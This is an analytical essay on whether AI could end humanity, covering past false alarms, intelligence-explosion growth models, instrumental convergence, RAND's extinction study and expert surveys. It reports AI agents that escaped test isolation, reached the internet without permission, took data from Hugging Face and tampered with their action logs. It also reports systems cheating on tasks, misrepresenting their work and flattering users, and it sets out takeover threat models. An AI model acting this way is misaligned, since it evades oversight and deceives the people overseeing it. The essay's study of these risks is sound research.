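Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s people feared that banks, lifts and air navigation systems would fail at once on 1 January 2000. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports that governments and companies spent as much as $500 billion on checks and repairs. In the first hour of 2000, the worst failure reported from Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that stamped the wrong date.

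Successful prevention looks the same as a false alarm. New Year's Day 2000 would have been quiet whether the Y2K repairs had saved the world's computers or there had been nothing to save. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, recalls that everyone claimed victory.

Quiggin, an Australian economist who had called the Y2K problem exaggerated before 2000, looked for people who had prepared little for it but came to no harm. Italy was the best example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British body, advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Neither country had serious trouble. Many small businesses in the United States were also unprepared, and few reported serious trouble.

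There was evidence before 2000 that the Y2K threat was overstated. Consultants had estimated that 35 per cent of the failures would come during 1999, as financial years rolled over, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so Quiggin concluded that the estimate implied no critical failures in 2000 either. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering, reached a similar view in December 1999. ERP Today's *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?* quotes him as writing that with no preparation at all "we would not have been much worse off".

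*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defends the spending. The committee estimated that the United States spent $100 billion, and judged this necessary given what experts were telling it in 1998 and early 1999. It listed some real faults, including delayed Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite system. Its members found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising". They suggested that the countries that started late had learned from the early ones, repaired more in the last two months than anyone realised, and had staff ready to run things by hand. But the committee also reported that late tests had cut the expected failure rate for embedded chips in lifts and other equipment from 2 or 3 per cent to 0.001 per cent.

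In *Y2K aftermath*, Robin Guenier (2000) compared the spending to fire insurance. He had run Taskforce 2000 and was defending his own record, but he fairly distinguished the falling aircraft that newspapers warned of from the mundane errors in business systems that engineers expected. Repairs to old payroll and accounting software probably prevented some of those errors, but Italy's experience makes it very hard to believe that they prevented a catastrophe.

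Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited for Y2K faults to appear and then fixed them. They didn't, he argues, because nobody got into trouble for preparing too much, while a manager who had advised waiting would be blamed for any failure. Waiting was sensible for Y2K because a broken payroll program could be repaired soon after it failed. Companies deal with many faults in today's AI products the same way. This approach would not work for the failure Carlsmith describes, because the people who would need to fix the AI would have lost control of it.

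Some people who give warnings want credit whenever the predicted disaster doesn't happen. Thomas Malthus expected population to outrun food, and H. G. Wells expected technology to crush society. Brown and Duguid call these predictions "self-unfulfilling prophecies" because they prompted people to act. They may be right, but they offer no evidence that Malthus's warning increased food production. Without a comparison case such as Italy, sceptics can dismiss warnings that worked as easily as believers can explain away predictions that failed.

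### Warnings that were right

The damage to the ozone layer is harder to dispute, because scientists measured it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole over Antarctica, far worse than anyone had predicted. Two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production, and the layer has begun to recover. If governments had acted fully in 1974, there might have been no hole, and people might now cite the warning about CFCs as a false alarm.

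The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* examines fourteen hazards of this kind. Doctors reported the first injuries from radiation in 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, decades before governments did much about it.

Warnings of nuclear war have nearly come true more than once. John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. Counting only whether war broke out leaves out these narrow escapes, which make the record weaker evidence of safety than it would be without them.

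The number of false alarms is disputed. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 health and environmental cases that various authors had called overreactions, and checked each against later scientific reviews. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a false alarm.

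That definition is strict because it requires that regulators acted on the fear and that later evidence gave high confidence that the danger didn't exist. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism doesn't qualify, because no government withdrew the vaccine. For someone who wants to know how often frightening claims are true, four is therefore too low a count, though eighty-eight is clearly too high.

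One of the four counts against reasoning from past cases. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. Officials noted that big epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due, and that no new strain had ever appeared without causing one. President Ford ordered vaccine for the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated, and some fell ill or died as a result.

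### What the count gives

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. It assumes that every case carries the same unknown chance *p* of disaster, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any cases are seen. The chance of seeing *n* harmless cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each harmless case makes high values of *p* less likely. Averaging *p* over its updated probabilities gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next case is a disaster. If *s* of the *n* cases were disasters, the chance is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

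The six alarms about coal, famine, ignition of the atmosphere, gene splicing, grey goo and Y2K did not come true as predicted. Under Laplace's rule of succession, six harmless cases imply a 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, chance that the next alarm will come true. That is close to Carlsmith's revised estimate for AI, so it does not help the sceptics' case. Lowering the figure to 1 per cent would take 98 harmless cases. A sceptic can find that many only by using broader criteria for what counts as a similar alarm, and the result then depends on the criteria chosen.

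| Cases counted | Number | Came true | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six alarms above | 6 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Alleged false alarms, taken at face value | 88 | 0 | 1.1% |
| The same list, keeping only cases that Hansen and Tickner judged clearly real or clearly false | about 33 | about 29 | 86% |
| Hazards chosen by the European Environment Agency | 14 | 14 | 94% |
| Years since August 1945 without a nuclear attack | 81 | 0 | 1.2% a year |

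Neither the 94 per cent nor the 1.1 per cent is reliable, because the agency chose hazards that had proved real, while the lower figure relies on authors who were looking for overreactions. Risks also look smaller when stated per year. The same rule that gives a 1.2 per cent chance of a nuclear attack in one year gives a 38 per cent chance of at least one in the next fifty. None of these figures is a probability of extinction, because "came true" covers everything from lung disease to nuclear war.

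Laplace's rule assumes that all the cases it counts are of the same kind. Whoever applies it to AI must first decide which kind of case AI is, and most of the disagreement is about that choice. The record is reassuring if AI is one more new technology, but grim if it is the arrival of a more capable competitor. Joy quotes Hans Moravec on South America's marsupials, almost all of which died out within a few thousand years of meeting mammals from the north. A sceptic can answer that marsupials did not design their rivals or test them first. That is a good answer, but it is about whether people can control what they build, which counting past alarms doesn't settle.

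The record of past predictions gives good reason to distrust confident forecasts that extend a trend to disaster by a stated date and ignore how people will respond. It gives much less reason to think there is no danger.

### The record that survivors can read

Extinction risk is also harder to estimate from past alarms, because only survivors can count them. If a thousand inhabited planets each faced six dangers in turn, and each danger had an even chance of killing everyone on a planet, about sixteen planets would survive all six. Historians on those planets would see six alarms and no extinctions. Using Laplace's rule, they would put the risk from the next danger at one in eight, when it is actually one in two. Their estimate would be too low because it omitted the planets where everyone died.

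This doesn't affect most of the cases above, because mass famine or a computer collapse would have left plenty of people to write about it. But it does apply to the fear that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. The atmosphere's survival of every test so far is poor evidence that the first one was safe, since nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Bethe's calculation is good evidence because its result didn't depend on whether anyone survived.

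Survivors can still learn something about their risk of extinction from a long enough past. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate how high the natural risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a risk of one in 14,000 a year, humans would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the risk is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second figure to one in 870,000.

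They then asked whether survivorship bias could have misled them. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any species able to date its own fossils must have a long past, however dangerous its world. In their simplest model, science depends on a chance step that could come early or late. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that reached science would mostly have done so early and would have a short past, whereas humans have a long one. In that model, the bias always loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two.

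The bounds fail only if science could hardly have developed much earlier than it did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. The bounds also fit the fossil record of other mammals, most of which are free of observer selection bias because they never produced observers.

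The result covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and every other natural danger that has stayed constant or declined, including those that nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover anything people have made. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 of those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take Kennedy's odds of nuclear war in 1962 and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. That would put the risk of extinction that year at more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes together. The one-in-a-thousand figure is illustrative, but the calculation shows how little we can infer from the long natural record about the risk from a new weapon.

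There is no record for superintelligence. With no cases to count, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, which is only the average of the values of *p* that the rule initially assumes are equally likely.

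## Objections to the argument that AI could end humanity

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so judging the danger means judging the argument for it. The argument has four steps: AI becomes more capable than humans, its goals differ from ours, it seeks power, and people cannot stop it. The most technical objections are to the first step, especially the idea that AI ability could suddenly far surpass ours.

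### How a runaway would work

An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve AI at an ever faster rate. The usual model of one comes from the economics of growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. With *A* for AI ability and *L* for research labour, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(1 − *β*) · *L*^*λ*

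The left side is the speed of improvement, and *c* is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If *λ* is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 68 per cent. *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *c* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as *A* rises. But if AI supplies the labour, *L* is computing power multiplied by the work AI does with each unit, and doubling *A* also doubles *L*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so it rises with every improvement if *λ*/*β* is greater than 1 and falls if the ratio is less than 1.

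*A* in this derivation is really AI's efficiency. The model describes a rapidly growing number of equally able researchers, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". Ord treats it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two kinds of improvement and reaches a stricter condition, which is that the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability must both exceed 1. It is therefore unclear whether the simple threshold is too high or too low.

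The answer also depends heavily on the values used in the equation. For technology across the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4, a ratio of 0.31. If AI research were like that, each doubling of *A* would cut the growth rate by about two-thirds. But the returns to AI research seem to be higher. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of the field. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months of full automation.

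Those estimates rest on little data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) used the same condition and found the evidence for explosive growth inconclusive but good enough to justify preparing for it.

A ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast explosion. Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, which gives a ratio of 1.2. Each doubling of ability then takes 7 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ability in the model becomes infinite after about 15 years. The speed depends on the starting pace and the gap between *λ* and *β*, as well as the ratio.

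A ratio below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Even with the whole-economy values, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that a rapid increase in AI research effort could raise the level of technology about 50-fold in a decade, which would take more than 300 years at the usual rate. Sceptics who rule out an explosion in AI progress therefore still have to show that progress won't be very fast.

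### Why progress might stall

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes the most thorough case against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that fast growth usually levels off. A well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but it is now 2026 and the population is about eight billion.

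Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects infinite growth. A curve that heads for infinity may still describe the early part of a process well, before some limit takes over. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. The comparison gives good reason to expect AI progress to level off at some point, but not to expect it to do so near human ability.

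Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on labour and equipment. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, since the easy discoveries would already have been made.

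That is right, but the growth model already includes it as *β*, and progress can still accelerate if *β* is smaller than *λ*. Chip companies had to hire and train every extra researcher, whereas better AI software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. The drug and chip figures show that *β* is well above zero, but not that it is larger than *λ* in AI research.

Bottlenecks are a harder problem for believers in an intelligence explosion. Thorstad points out that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and new chips take years to make. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments. If it replaces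 them easily, the threshold is the same as before. If it doesn't, an explosion requires *β* to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. That condition is very hard to believe, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest systems, but researchers already use very small experiments to predict some large-scale results, and may get better at it.

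Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. Training a leading AI system can take three months or more. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed to produce each new generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can also outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite, and Ord's simplest example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*.

This result makes a true mathematical singularity less likely, but AI could still improve too fast for people to control. If each generation took three months and was ten times as capable as the last, AI would become ten thousand times as capable in a year.

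Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in hardware need not bring exponential growth in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. Whether gains are linear, however, depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used in chess, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chess programs also overtook the best humans long ago without any intelligence explosion.

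Thorstad makes a stronger case against the arguments that believers had offered. Bostrom claimed that AI would get easier to improve as it got better, and cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He assumed that this doubling had come from roughly constant effort, but the effort had grown enormously. The philosopher David Chalmers relied on the contrast between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person. That is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

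### The measurements of 2026

Thorstad wrote before anyone had good measurements of AI doing AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of that work, which is choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight new research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept them secret so that no AI system could have seen the answers.

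The system under test described each experiment in words but wrote none of the code. A second AI system, the same one in every run, carried out the experiment on a single specialised chip and reported the results. The first system then designed another experiment, and the process repeated until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt at each as their standard. They then compared how much chip time people and machines needed to reach the same score.

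Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency and about a thirtieth of their cost. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the system refused to attempt one of the eight problems. The efficiency of the leading systems doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then.

The quality of the final results has improved at a steady rate, with the systems' scores relative to the experts' doubling about every 14.6 months if computing power is ignored. A sceptic can fairly say that AI now finds a good answer much faster, but that its best answers are improving no faster than before.

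In the growth model, though, reaching the same answer faster is what counts. A researcher who needs half as many hours of experiments gains as much as one whose chips run twice as fast, so choosing experiments better partly relieves the shortage of computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of an explosion driven by better choice of experiments alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They rightly call this substitution naive. The three-month trend covers less than a year, and the problems had quick feedback and easily checked answers, both of which much of the research at AI companies lacks.

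Evidence from inside the companies supports the same conclusion. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, cite Anthropic figures showing that AI systems wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The figures also show that the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains haven't reached the level needed for an explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close.

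These figures make part of an earlier sceptical paper out of date. On 30 November 2025, El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed any of three things the case for catastrophe requires: sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that resists correction. El Louadi is still strictly right about self-improvement, since no AI system has improved itself through many generations without people. But El Louadi also wrote that experiments in self-improvement always stalled after a cycle or two, and that human researchers had originated every major advance in design. That record is much less reassuring now that machines do a quarter of one leading company's research work with little supervision.

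El Louadi's statistics were weak evidence of diminishing returns even at the time. Annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But the best systems were already close to the maximum score of 100 per cent, so their gains had to shrink whatever was happening to their abilities.

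The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will keep improving but expect it to transform society over decades, which would leave time to notice and correct mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new method changes the world only after people have built products with it and organisations have adapted their work to those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and routines.

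Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change, but it would do less to prevent runaway progress in AI research. AI companies use new systems internally before they sell them, and they don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adapt. A very capable system could exist inside one company while most offices were still learning to use an older one. Whether it could harm anyone outside would depend on its goals and on what it could get control of.

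### Whether its goals would differ from ours

Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to understand that killing everyone is wrong. Bostrom replies with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Thorstad says greater intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, but adds that the machine would also need suitable moral motivation.

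El Louadi objects that today's systems invent facts, repeat the biases in their training data and flatter their users, faults that look nothing like hostile ambition. Flattery in particular suggests too much deference to people. El Louadi also says that standard techniques have cut the rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude, year after year.

An AI system that flatters its users is misaligned in a small way, because it has learned to seek approval when its makers wanted accuracy. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. TasteVal gives some support to each side. Its reviewers caught systems breaking the rules, most often by training on data reserved for checking their work, but found no cheating in the final submissions of the four most advanced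 systems.

Misalignment of this everyday kind is therefore well established, and developers can clearly reduce it. Nobody knows whether the same methods will work on a system that understands its training better than its trainers do. None of these faults is lethal, so the argument for catastrophe needs a further reason to expect a mistaken goal to become dangerous.

### Whether almost any goal makes power useful

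Instrumental convergence is supposed to provide that reason. Suppose an AI has to choose between two doors. Behind the first, someone switches it off. Behind the second, it can choose among three other outcomes. If its preferences are random, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will choose the second door three times out of four. It avoids being switched off without any fear of death, because most of the outcomes it might prefer are behind the second door.

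In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test how far this reasoning extends. Gallow imagined a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices it would tend to make. It would favour choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires from changing, and give it more options later. But Gallow found that the agent would have no general tendency to gather resources or improve itself, both of which Bostrom had predicted. Gallow concluded that rationality alone gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

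Developers don't choose goals at random, however, and this could make the tendency stronger or weaker. Companies train AI agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles, which rewards whatever helps the agents finish. They also train agents to stay within limits and accept correction. Nobody can tell from a theorem about random desires which kind of training will have more influence.

Thorstad's later paper on power-seeking argues that although some power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that an AI would pursue power until humanity had permanently lost its own. An AI that tutors children might do slightly better with more computing power, but it would gain nothing obvious from overthrowing a government. Seizing power also takes effort and risks failure. The argument for catastrophe holds only if the AI's goals always benefit from more resources, or if it sees people as a threat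 to those goals.

Those who fear catastrophe can answer that the effort and risk of seizing power would do little to restrain a system much more capable than we are. Most people with modest aims don't try to seize a country, partly because they would fail. A system that expected to succeed easily might seize power for a small gain. How much this step supports the argument therefore depends partly on the next step, which is about whether people could stop such a system.

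Even a powerful AI might prefer a deal to a war. Many scholars of war see it as a failure of bargaining, because fighting destroys some of what the two sides want, and both would usually do better to divide it peacefully. They fight when they disagree about who would win, or when neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. Both problems could be severe between people and a superintelligence. They would have no past wars from which to judge each other's strength, and no court could make the stronger side keep its promises.

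### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents were working on cybersecurity tests and were supposed to stay isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet without permission and took private information from the platform. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

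METR, which relies on the leading AI companies for free use of their models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

The incident is good evidence for a limited form of instrumental convergence. Nobody had told the agents to value access, information or secrecy, yet they pursued all three because these helped with the task. The incident also makes El Louadi's claim about strategic awareness very hard to maintain. Hundreds of agents worked together towards an unauthorised end and tried to hide the evidence, which is close to what most people would mean by strategic awareness.

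The incident is weak evidence that AI systems seek lasting control over people. The agents were looking for information about a test, and they were doing hacking exercises at the time, so breaking into a computer system was close to their assigned work, although they had no right to break into this one. A single incident also doesn't show how often such things happen, or whether agents doing ordinary office work would behave the same way.

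El Louadi's third claim, that nobody has seen lethal misalignment that resists correction, still holds. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in showed early forms of several of these abilities, but not the long-term planning that a takeover would require.

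### From motive to extinction

Gary Marcus argues that even if machines had superior minds and a motive to take over, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, but doesn't believe they are trying to take over now or will be soon. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had said on television that the human species might not be here in five years.

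Marcus says he has "never, ever seen anyone from that world" deal with this question in a sophisticated way. The best attempt he knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. He also complains that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that has long studied nuclear war, tried to fill in that stage in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They assumed that an AI might try to kill everyone, and asked only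 whether it could succeed using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

An AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all the usable farmland. Civilisation might collapse, but some people would survive.

The team took disease more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The researchers thought that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them separately.

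Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange their production on that scale without anyone stopping it.

In all three cases, Vermeer writes, the AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after the society that maintained it had collapsed. He considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to, and concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. The Sociable summarised the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself.

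The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, responded in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods RAND considered. That is a fair warning against treating the list as complete, but it isn't evidence that a fourth method exists. One reader made much the same point and asked for a concrete example.

The group's better argument is that a conqueror doesn't have to kill everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time, for example by ordering some people to build weapons for use against the rest.

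RAND set a stricter test than the argument for catastrophe has to pass, because Carlsmith concludes only that people permanently lose power. Reading the report as an answer to Carlsmith confuses that outcome with extinction.

The Rotterdam comparison is weaker than it looks. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their cities, and allies abroad helped to free them five years later. An AI would need an equivalent of that army, and it would have to prevent any rescue, everywhere and permanently. Carlsmith lists abilities such as hacking, persuasion and access to money or weapons. Thorstad replies that nobody has shown in enough detail how these would give an AI permanent control of humanity. The same objection applies to the Observatory's argument.

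### How much time people would have to respond

Thorstad also points out that those who give up the idea of an intelligence explosion have more to prove. If AI improves over decades, other AI systems can compete with the most powerful one, and people can learn from earlier failures. Chan and colleagues think AI may surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics well before it does so in general, which would give society more time. They are less hopeful about threats that spread by themselves. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

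The need for physical experiments might also slow a superintelligence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that inventing a new weapon or material takes experiments, and that intelligence helps to choose an experiment but can't make a cell grow faster. In Luuk's model, an agent uses skill to pick a productive experiment with probability *s*, and otherwise picks at random. If a share *q* of the possible experiments is productive, the agent's chance of success on each attempt is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

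If a researcher has *s* = 0.1, a superintelligence has *s* = 0.9, and one experiment in every hundred is productive, the researcher succeeds 10.9 per cent of the time and the superintelligence 90.1 per cent. The superintelligence therefore makes progress about eight times as fast. With these values of *s*, it can never be more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1), however rare productive experiments are. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly took about 95 times as long to finish when each experiment took 100 times as long.

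The limit of nine follows from the skill Luuk assigns to the human researcher, which nobody has measured. With a human skill of 0.0009, the lowest value Luuk tried, the limit is 1,000, and the simulated advantage reached 82. Luuk also gives every agent the same time per experiment, but a cleverer one might find quicker tests or replace some of them with calculation. The model makes it hard to believe that an AI could invent a new physical technology within hours, but it gives little reason to rule out months.

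Luuk accepts that purely digital attacks are an exception, because an AI can test software almost instantly. In the digital simulations, requiring human approval at certain points cut the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The same reasoning supports the common suggestion that people could switch off a dangerous system. Both safeguards assume that the AI can't get around the people in charge, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already got past the limits set for their test.

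## How the probability of AI catastrophe is estimated and how far it can be trusted

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ enormously. Rose Hadshar, who analysed a forecasting tournament on the subject with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists one estimate of 0.0005 per cent by 2120. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent ("P(doom)" is the field's slang for this probability). Most figures in public debate come from surveys, forecasting tournaments, or multiplying together the probabilities of each step in an argument.

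### Surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest survey, which asked AI researchers how likely an AI catastrophe is. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed about 18,500 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. They offered $50 for a reply and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely than others to answer. The response rate could still have biased the results, although Grace and colleagues checked and found no large bias.

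Each person asked about extinction saw one of three versions of the question. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but they specified different causes or time limits.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
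| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The mean (average) estimates are two to three times as high as the median (middle) estimates because a minority of researchers gave very large probabilities.

The answers about loss of control are inconsistent with the others, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of those ways put together. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, and the medians were also 5 and 10 per cent in their 2022 survey, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely.

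Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. It did not give the same chance of their being able to do every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. They suspect that AI researchers would be less easily swayed, but warn that their respondents, though experts in AI, have no special skill at forecasting.

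Many of the AI researchers surveyed may not be experts in AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many skilled researchers have had little exposure to the field's main ideas. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers. This may be because the arguments persuade those who study them, or because people who are already worried study them more, and a survey taken at a single moment can't show which.

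Selection bias is much stronger in a February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. Nearly everyone there had chosen to work on the danger, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas.

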